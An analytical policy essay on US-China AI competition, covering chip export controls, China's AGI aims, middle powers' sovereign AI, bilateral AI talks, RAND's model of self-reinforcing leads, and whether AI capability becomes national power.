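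In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, attributes the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, went on to advise the White House on technology. After ChatGPT's release, important members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI.

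This part of the history only partly supports the article's title. The people it names came from research institutes and government rather than AI companies, and they acted before chatbots made those companies famous. But Matheny already had a link to the technology industry through his work at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

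Since then, companies have more openly used the race to argue for policies they favour. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect AI developers' right to train on copyrighted material, and warned that America might otherwise lose to China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such policies would also help the companies' profits.

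China also gave American officials reasons to worry. In 2017 its government announced a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The firms therefore probably strengthened an existing fear. The idea also no longer seems to depend on them, since several leaders of AI companies now want development to slow down while Trump still talks about winning.

### Is China trying to build AGI?

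Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026) says their goal is to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes nearly the opposite view. It notes that the city of Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local programmes since 2020, and argues that "AI Plus", a national plan of August 2025, added targets linked to AGI.

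*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI. It concludes that no single interpretation is enough and that the approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one.

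China's aims may be mixed, because different people there want different things. The founder of DeepSeek has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in September 2025 of building superintelligence. Central planners may care more about using AI in factories. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so a local plan that appears to be for human-level machines may only be for a chatbot that can do many jobs.

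AI Plus is mostly about adoption. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and calls for more than 70 percent uptake of AI-enabled devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is, which supports Chan's interpretation. But the Jamestown Foundation argues that the party sees breakthroughs and adoption as reinforcing each other, because breakthroughs would give it control over its own general AI and adoption would bring commercial value and political legitimacy. If that is right, a large adoption programme is weak evidence of whether China also wants AGI.

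China appears willing to give up some computing power now for independence later. A government that expected AGI to settle everything within two or three years would buy every H200 chip it could get and give them to its best laboratories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered very few as it tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Beijing also put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into its third national chip fund in 2024, and officials encouraged DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips. But Bessent has a reason to make the chip sales look harmless, and Chinese firms can also rent or smuggle chips, so Beijing may be less patient than the low orders suggest.

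China is also investing heavily in machines that use AI in the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes robotaxi services expanding in cities around the world and companies racing to make humanoid robots by the thousands. China's overlapping hardware industries and cheap manufacturing give it a sizable advantage in building these machines. The aim seems to be wealth, but having many robot factories would also increase a country's military potential.

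The Chinese Communist Party limits its pursuit of growth to protect its hold on power. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Developers have to spend time making their models politically safe, and some users get worse answers. A government that wanted only wealth or the fastest possible progress would not impose these rules.

China presents itself abroad as a generous partner. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. These offers could help poorer countries and also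 bring China customers and influence over technical standards. But a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favour sharing, so the offers are poor evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

### What middle powers can hope for

According to Segal, middle powers hope to gain an advantage in one part of the AI industry and use it to depend less on the United States and China. A country with full *sovereign AI* would control its own chips, data centres, models and services, and how much of that control a country needs depends on its goals.

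| Middle power | Main asset | Main aim | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A rich market and the Dutch firm ASML's chipmaking machines | Less reliance on American firms, under European law | American chips and cloud services |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy and land for data centres | An industry to follow oil, and influence abroad | American export licences |
| India | Vast numbers of engineers and users | Affordable AI for development, including in Indian languages | Foreign chips and cloud services |
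| South Korea | Memory chips from SK Hynix and Samsung | A place among the top three AI powers | Nvidia's processors and American military protection |

The European Commission wants up to five "gigafactories", each a data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips, and plans a €20 billion fund to support them. If each chip had the computing power of two and a half H100s, the five would together equal 1.25 million H100s, less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. That could support a serious developer but probably wouldn't let Europe catch the leaders, and Europe would still have to buy most of its processors from American companies. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American technology, so the US government has some control over where they are exported.

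The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in accepting dependence on the United States to become more important to it. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, equal to about a sixth of the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of that year. OpenAI is among the planned users. But the campus needs American chips, and the American government can refuse to license them. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The UAE will probably remain dependent on the United States, even if it becomes too useful for Washington to ignore.

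India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years and had collected about 38,000 processors by 2025. Even if each matched an H100, together they would provide about 3 percent of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic. India has little chance of leading at the frontier on this budget, but it could still benefit from adopting AI, since an open-weight model that works in Hindi and Tamil may be enough for many clinics and schools. Xi's BRICS proposal offers India an alternative to American suppliers, but soldiers died on India's disputed border with China in 2020, so India has good reasons not to replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

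South Korea's government chose five teams in 2025 to build national models, and Nvidia agreed that October to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea has the strongest bargaining position of the four because its firms make memory chips. But if it withheld them in a dispute, those firms would lose their best customers and Micron, their American rival, would gain. South Korea also relies on the United States for protection against North Korea. Its leverage is probably enough to secure supplies and good prices, but not to change American policy.

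None of these countries can soon make every part of an AI system by itself, but partial independence can still be useful as insurance against a cut-off. Suppose foreign AI adds $100 billion a year to a country's economy, and a weaker domestic backup costing $2 billion a year would save $60 billion of that during a year-long cut-off. The backup is worth buying if the yearly risk of such a cut-off is above about 3 percent. If a cut-off lasted only 18 days, like the American controls of June 2026, the yearly risk would have to be above about two-thirds.

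The main argument for sovereign AI is therefore the fear of a long cut-off, perhaps in a war or a bitter trade dispute. A country could prepare fairly cheaply by keeping a good open-weight model on its own servers. Its existing chips would keep working for several years after an embargo, though it would fall further behind. If advanced AI begins to improve itself, the backup model might soon be too weak to provide much protection.

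### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Observers in both countries saw reasons for Washington to talk that had little to do with preventing accidents. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

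Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described the AI part of the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two sides proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

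Trump and Xi approved a dialogue on AI and an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The lack of any commitment to limit AI development probably matters more than the different names.

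Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would check compliance.

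The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Press reports up to early December do not confirm that it took place. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen covered AI but was a separate event.

Governments give up little by holding talks like these, so the talks are consistent with almost any aim. Even a government that wanted to dominate its rival would prefer to avoid an accidental war. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Either government would give stronger evidence that it puts safety first if it made a sacrifice, such as delaying a promising model or sharing test results that exposed its own developers' mistakes.

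### Why today's aims may not last

Governments have reasons to hide an ambition for dominance, so their reassurances are weak evidence of what they want. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government secretly wants dominance. If a government with this aim would promise restraint 90 percent of the time, and one without it 95 percent of the time, hearing the promise should lower the estimate only to 29 percent. Selling good chips to a rival is stronger evidence. If a government that wanted dominance would do this 20 percent of the time, and one that didn't would do it 60 percent of the time, the sale should lower the estimate from 30 to about 13 percent.

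A government that wanted dominance might still sell advanced chips because it thought AGI was decades away. If it later decided that AGI was close, its behaviour would change abruptly even though its aim had not. The H200 sales therefore do not prove that Washington has modest goals, nor do China's small orders prove that Beijing does.

CNAS expects choices to change across four phases, in which both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and finally both do. It recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. These are a think tank's proposals rather than American policy, but they show how quickly a country that now asks for stability might consider much more aggressive action. Even if Colby's assurance to China is sincere,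 it might not last once one country is about to reach AGI.

AGI has risen among Beijing's priorities, which is consistent with Waltz's view that competition makes rivals more alike, though China's censorship and preference for domestic chips show that large differences remain. Fear could also make both governments more cautious, particularly after an accident that they could not blame on each other. Which way they move may depend on whether they notice the same danger at the same time. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, so one government could change its aims while the other was still planning for the old ones.

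## Whether a lead in AI widens or closes

A government's aims depend partly on whether it expects a lead in AI to last. So far, other developers have matched each new generation of released models within months or, at most, a year or two. That could change if AI comes to do most AI research, or if the leading country uses its extra income to buy more hardware than any rival can afford.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma (2026) presents a model that defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feeds on itself and so widens, whatever its current size. The leader doesn't need the power to coerce anyone, which is the main difference from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

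### How the RAND model works

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and either could be a single country. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of it their economies use), hardware (the chips, data centres and power available to run it) and other capital, such as factories. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work people do and stays under human control.

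The leader begins with an outside advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps grow or shrink only through their effects on themselves and on one another:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (negative) or grows (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
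| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β (beta) | How much a lead in deployment adds to the lead in technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ (rho) | How much a lead in technology adds to the lead in deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ (mu) | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. A λ of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

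When hardware is plentiful, technology and deployment reinforce each other. A bloc with better AI uses more of it, and using it produces data and experience that improve the AI. Meanwhile, the follower imitates the leader's technology and adopts more AI itself. If λx is negative, the lead widens when

βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of the loop. The right side is the product of the two catch-up rates, which is positive because both rates are negative. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, the left side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the lead widens. This happens because a deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of 1.33 (0.2 ÷ 0.15) despite imitation, and that technology gap can sustain a deployment gap of about 3.6 (1.33 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15), much larger than the original.

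When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot run all the AI it would like to, so its effective lead in deployment is only as large as its lead in hardware. The loop now passes through income, because better AI makes the leader richer and the leader spends some of the money on more hardware. The lead widens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The right side includes μ because a hardware lead also raises income directly, which slows that lead's decline. In the stable gap case, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the lead shrinks.

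With plentiful hardware, the gaps in this example would eventually grow by about 13 percent a year, doubling in just over five years. But hardware would not stay plentiful, because the leader's deployment would soon outgrow it. With scarce hardware, the gaps would eventually shrink by only about 2 percent a year and take more than 30 years to halve. A lead could therefore last for a generation even while the gaps are shrinking.

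In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, a lead widens even though every gap would quickly shrink by itself. All three λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The lead widens whether hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.04) or scarce (0.09 against 0.02). If factories and other capital adjust slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but it still opens if the loop between technology and deployment is already strong enough.

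A positive λx means that the technology gap grows by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, although the term usually describes how fast AI improves rather than how far apart two countries are. When λx is positive, the right-hand side of each condition can't be above zero across the ranges in the table, so the lead widens even if the other loops are very weak.

### What the simulations can and cannot show

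Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from these ranges. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts. In every version, between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, and between 39 and 62 percent produced a leader with at least 100 times the follower's income.

| Head start | How fast capital adjusts | Converging | Diverging, but less than 100-fold | 100-fold or more |
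|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that budget would be ten times the follower's entire income. But in the diverging runs that fell short of this threshold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. In many runs that count as a decisive economic advantage, the gap would therefore look like ordinary inequality between countries for a long time.

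These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so none of them is the probability that a lead will widen. In the simulations, every value of λx between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely. About 62.5 percent of runs therefore had a positive value, which builds in an intelligence explosion from the start. Convergence occurred only in the other 37.5 percent of runs, and in more than half of them. If the upper limit had been 0.10 instead of 0.50, about 40 to 47 percent of all runs would have converged.

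An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the simulation runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 runs reached that gap without one. By my arithmetic, about 78 percent of the runs with an explosion reached it, compared with about 5 percent of the runs without. The simulations therefore give little support to the idea that ordinary reinvestment and learning would be enough for extreme dominance, though they show it is possible.

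The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to defend. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research then makes the leader's progress four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress affects the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, which gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53. But this is an amount to add to the gap each year, and the model uses it as a rate at which the gap compounds. If the gap grew by a fixed 0.5 a year, a 10 percent lead would become a lead of about 160 times after ten years. If it compounded at a rate of 0.5, the same lead would grow to more than a million times.

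Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, even an unstable lead would level off at a large but finite size. The model also leaves out alliances, trade in AI services and any third bloc that might help the follower. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma stresses that the model measures income rather than military power.

### When a follower tries to stop the leader

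Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by restricting the leader once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" tightly limits the leader's advanced chips and makes it harder to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years, in runs where the gap would otherwise have passed that level.

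| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better without an explosion because the leader's advantage then depends on hardware and deployment, which the follower's policy slows directly. With an explosion, the gap comes mainly from the leader's technology, and even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average.

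Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That holds when there is an explosion, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. Without an explosion, force seemed to matter more. Moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate, and strong denial worked about as well at a fivefold gap as it did earlier. There were only about 80 such runs, so small differences mean little.

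It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chips. It would need to control something the leader could not replace, such as TSMC's factories or ASML's machines, or have allies who did. American chip controls are the opposite case, in which the leader is trying to hold back the follower.

### How far behind the followers are

The best regular measurements compare open-weight models with the most capable closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That was a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The change is too small to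 show that the lead is widening.

The lag is longer for some skills. The UK AI Security Institute estimates it at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. It was about 7 months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about its assembly. An average lag can thus understate the delay in the skill a government cares about.

The lag has been longer in the past. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months later.

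A lag in months can also make a follower look closer than it is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on another combined index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4 months measure how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, and nobody knew how long open models would take to reach 60. All these comparisons also leave out models that developers use internally before releasing them.

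GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models come from Chinese companies, so the open-weight lag also roughly measures the gap between the United States and China. It might overstate the gap if Chinese companies keep better models to themselves, and understate it if American companies do.

The lag is shorter than China's shortage of compute would suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year the compute used for training grows four- to fivefold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 12 to 15 a year. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if both countries had the same algorithms and devoted the same share of their compute to their best model, China would be about nine months behind. The comparison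 is crude, since the American total is split among several firms, which use much of it to serve customers. But it suggests that Chinese developers are either concentrating their compute well or getting help from the leaders' work.

### How followers catch up

Published research is the cheapest source of help, because a follower can use a method without paying for the failed experiments behind it. Even when a company publishes nothing, a successful product shows the company's rivals which approach is worth trying. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but the model's release showed that training a model to reason at length could work.

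A follower can also use *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them, but the follower needs access to the better model, and the copy may do worse on problems unlike the ones it trained on. A follower can therefore use distillation to stay close to the leader, but will find it harder to overtake the leader that way. A developer can limit distillation by watching for customers who send huge numbers of systematic questions, or by not releasing its best model.

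Stealing the leading model's weights could close the gap in a day, though the thief would not necessarily learn how to build the next model. If AI did most AI research, a stolen model would be far more valuable because it could help the thief design a successor. It would be most valuable to a country that already had plenty of chips.

These routes make λx more negative in Sytsma's model. They also depend on the leader in different ways, so a fast follower in 2026 might not remain one. If leading developers began to keep their best systems internal, for safety, for profit or under government orders, distillation and imitation would slow and theft would become more tempting. Masoud expects some capabilities to become cheap and widely available while others still depend on scarce compute, data and skill at fitting AI into existing organisations.

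### What chip controls have done

American export controls have probably widened the gap in hardware more than the gap in models. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that Chinese developers still need the foreign chips that the controls restrict. But some of the hardware gap would exist without the controls, because American companies invest far more in AI. Smuggling and rented compute have weakened the controls.

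The lag in models shrank while the controls tightened. The first broad controls came in October 2022, before GPT-4, and open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4's abilities. By 2026 the average lag was about four months. This makes it hard to argue that the controls have kept China far from the frontier, but it does not prove that they failed. The lag might have been even shorter without them, and it also depends on what American companies decide to release.

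DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of a Chinese developer using chips more efficiently to make up for a shortage. Sytsma points out that such gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. A country might have an excellent model but too few chips to run it for every hospital, factory and laboratory. Sytsma concludes that export controls may be "necessary but not sufficient" for keeping a lead, because China could also gain an advantage through large-scale deployment and construction.

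Suppose that, in the stable gap case, controls slow the decline of the hardware gap, so that λh moves from −0.15 to −0.10. The right side of Sytsma's scarce-hardware condition then falls from 0.015 to 0.0075, below the left side's 0.01, and the lead begins to widen. Formally, the controls have created a decisive economic advantage, but the gaps would grow by only about 1 percent a year and take nearly 60 years to double, so nobody would notice the difference for a long time.

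China's response could also cancel the effect. If Chinese developers imitated American technology faster, so that λx moved from −0.15 to −0.25, the right side would rise to 0.0125 and the lead would shrink again. A stronger Chinese chip industry could do the same by making λh more negative. Huawei has become China's main source of AI computing power, which is a sign that this might happen, although its chips are still worse for training.

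Chip controls may matter more if AI begins to do much of the research. A country with more chips could then run more AI researchers, and a country with a tenth as much compute might have far fewer. China's models could fall further behind even if its engineers remained just as good at imitation.

### Is AI research feeding on itself?

AI already helps build better AI, but progress can still slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Even fully automated research would not guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress gets faster even if developers stop adding people and compute.

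Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so this is 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms has the same effect as 1 percent more training compute, which adds 0.065 ECI points.
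- The remaining quantity is how much useful research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. This is the hardest to measure.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. The best available figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over the previous year or so, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

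The true figure is probably below 9 percent a point. People tend to misjudge how much AI helps them, and a 2025 trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Research also needs experiments, so an engineer who writes code four times as fast does not produce four times as many discoveries. A figure of 15 percent a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

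The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If the newer estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point. The engineers' fourfold gain, taken at face value, would then be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold again. The available evidence therefore leans against self-sustaining acceleration today but does not rule it out.

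Several trends suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, which could widen a lead. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. All of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. OpenAI's figure is perhaps the most persuasive, because the company could have used that compute for something else.

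The main reason to doubt that AIs doing AI research would set off an explosion of progress is that other parts of research may become bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million AIs doing research would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Easy improvements could also run out. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's power productively, even a very capable AI can only double its speed. The result could be a short spurt of progress that a hurried government might mistake for the start of an explosion.

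AI may also improve quickly at work whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, without improving much at judgement or messy practical work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could help the leading state build better algorithms, and perhaps cyber weapons, while doing much less for its hospitals and factories.

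### From faster research to a wider gap between countries

Faster research would widen the gap between countries only if the leader kept enough of the benefit. If the follower could download or copy nearly the same AI researcher, both countries would speed up. At present, if each point raised research productivity by 9 percent, an 8-point advantage would make the leader's research about twice as productive as that of a follower with only open-weight models. If each point raised it by 15 percent, the leader's research would be about three times as productive. These figures are generous because the 9 percent is probably too high and Chinese companies can also use their own unreleased models.

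The gap in capability could also grow while the lag in months stayed constant, as in Cotra's example of a three-month lead. If AI improved three times as fast, a four-month lag would equal three times as many ECI points. In Sytsma's terms, the technology gap would grow even though the follower was copying as quickly as before.

Another feedback loop is already operating through revenue, as better models bring in money that pays for more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still provide most of the money AI companies spend. Investors can fund a company that is behind before it earns much, and a state can fund one even if it never makes a profit. The loop is therefore probably weaker between the United States and China than between two ordinary companies, as long as China is willing to pay.

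### Measurements that would show a change

Outsiders can already partly tell whether a lead is widening or closing by measuring the lag in ECI points as well as months. Most of the other useful evidence is inside companies. Most of the measurements below were suggested by Sytsma or by Cunningham and colleagues, and the warning signs are partly my own.

| What to measure | Sign that a lead is starting to feed on itself |
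|---|---|
| The lag of the best Chinese and open-weight models | The gap in points grows while the lag in months stays the same |
| The research gain from each new model | More than about 15 percent for each ECI point |
| Training compute and algorithmic efficiency since 2024 | Algorithms improve faster than research effort grows |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Progress speeds up although staff and experiments do not increase |
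| Each country's investment in AI hardware | A growing income gap leads to a growing gap in new hardware |
| How much customers' use improves the next model | Widely used models improve faster than equally good models with few users |

The research gain is the most important of these and the hardest to measure. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve. An easier method would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers without adding compute would help very little, adding AI researchers would probably help little too.

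Governments would also need to compare models before release. A developer whose public models were four months ahead could have a much better model in internal use, and this hidden gap would probably grow first if AI research began to accelerate. Anthropic and OpenAI could report the ECI scores of their best internal models to an official tester without publishing the models or explaining how they work. The American government could then estimate how far those models were ahead of China's released models, but it would still have to guess how good Chinese companies' unreleased models were.

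## Whether more capable AI becomes national power

A government that knew exactly how far ahead its models were would still have to work out what it could do with the lead. Jacob Stokes of CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster growth, influence over the information people receive, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects that follow. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks turning capability into power could sometimes prove unworkable. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz likewise questions the assumption that AGI is a single threshold and that crossing it immediately increases a country's capabilities.

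### Growth, information, accidents and politics

Growth of 30 percent a year would make a country enormously rich if others could not copy it, but Horowitz's work on armed forces suggests that wealth becomes military power only through organisations. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would need factories and thousands of small production decisions. He therefore suspects that the biggest gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. He thinks this depends more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

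Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* says AGI could change international security most sharply through its effects on information. A state whose models answered most of the world's questions could use them to favour its own account of a war or an election. But its rivals would run campaigns too, and Fearon expects the result to be more distrust and division. He thinks it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted. A government might therefore weaken a rival through propaganda without gaining any influence over its decisions.

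Losing control of AI can turn a country's lead into a disadvantage. RAND (2026) suggests judging AI by the benefits that remain after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10 percent of its output from AI and loses 7 percent to incidents, while a more cautious country gains 6 percent and loses 1 percent. The cautious country comes out ahead, with a net gain of 5 percent compared with 3 percent.

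Political effects are the hardest to predict. A country that lost many jobs quickly might spend its new wealth on keeping order, or elect a government that restricted AI. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, so that countries do not become more divided as their capabilities grow.

### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest test

Most claims about AI dominance depend on the remaining mechanism, new military capabilities. Anyone who makes such a claim has to explain how the leading state would deal with a rival that has a *secure second strike*, meaning it could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and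 a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion even without a powerful ally.

Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. As a current example, Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

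Nuclear weapons do not protect every interest or every state. A nuclear power may not risk its cities over a distant island or a trade rule, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. A state that led in AI but could not conquer Russia might still dominate the UAE, unless a nuclear ally protected the UAE. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory its opponent values less, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But on balance he expects AI to favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers must cross ground under increasingly accurate fire.

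LawAI, a research institute, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the AGI race than AGI does. In its view, the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever wins.

### How reliable a first strike would have to be

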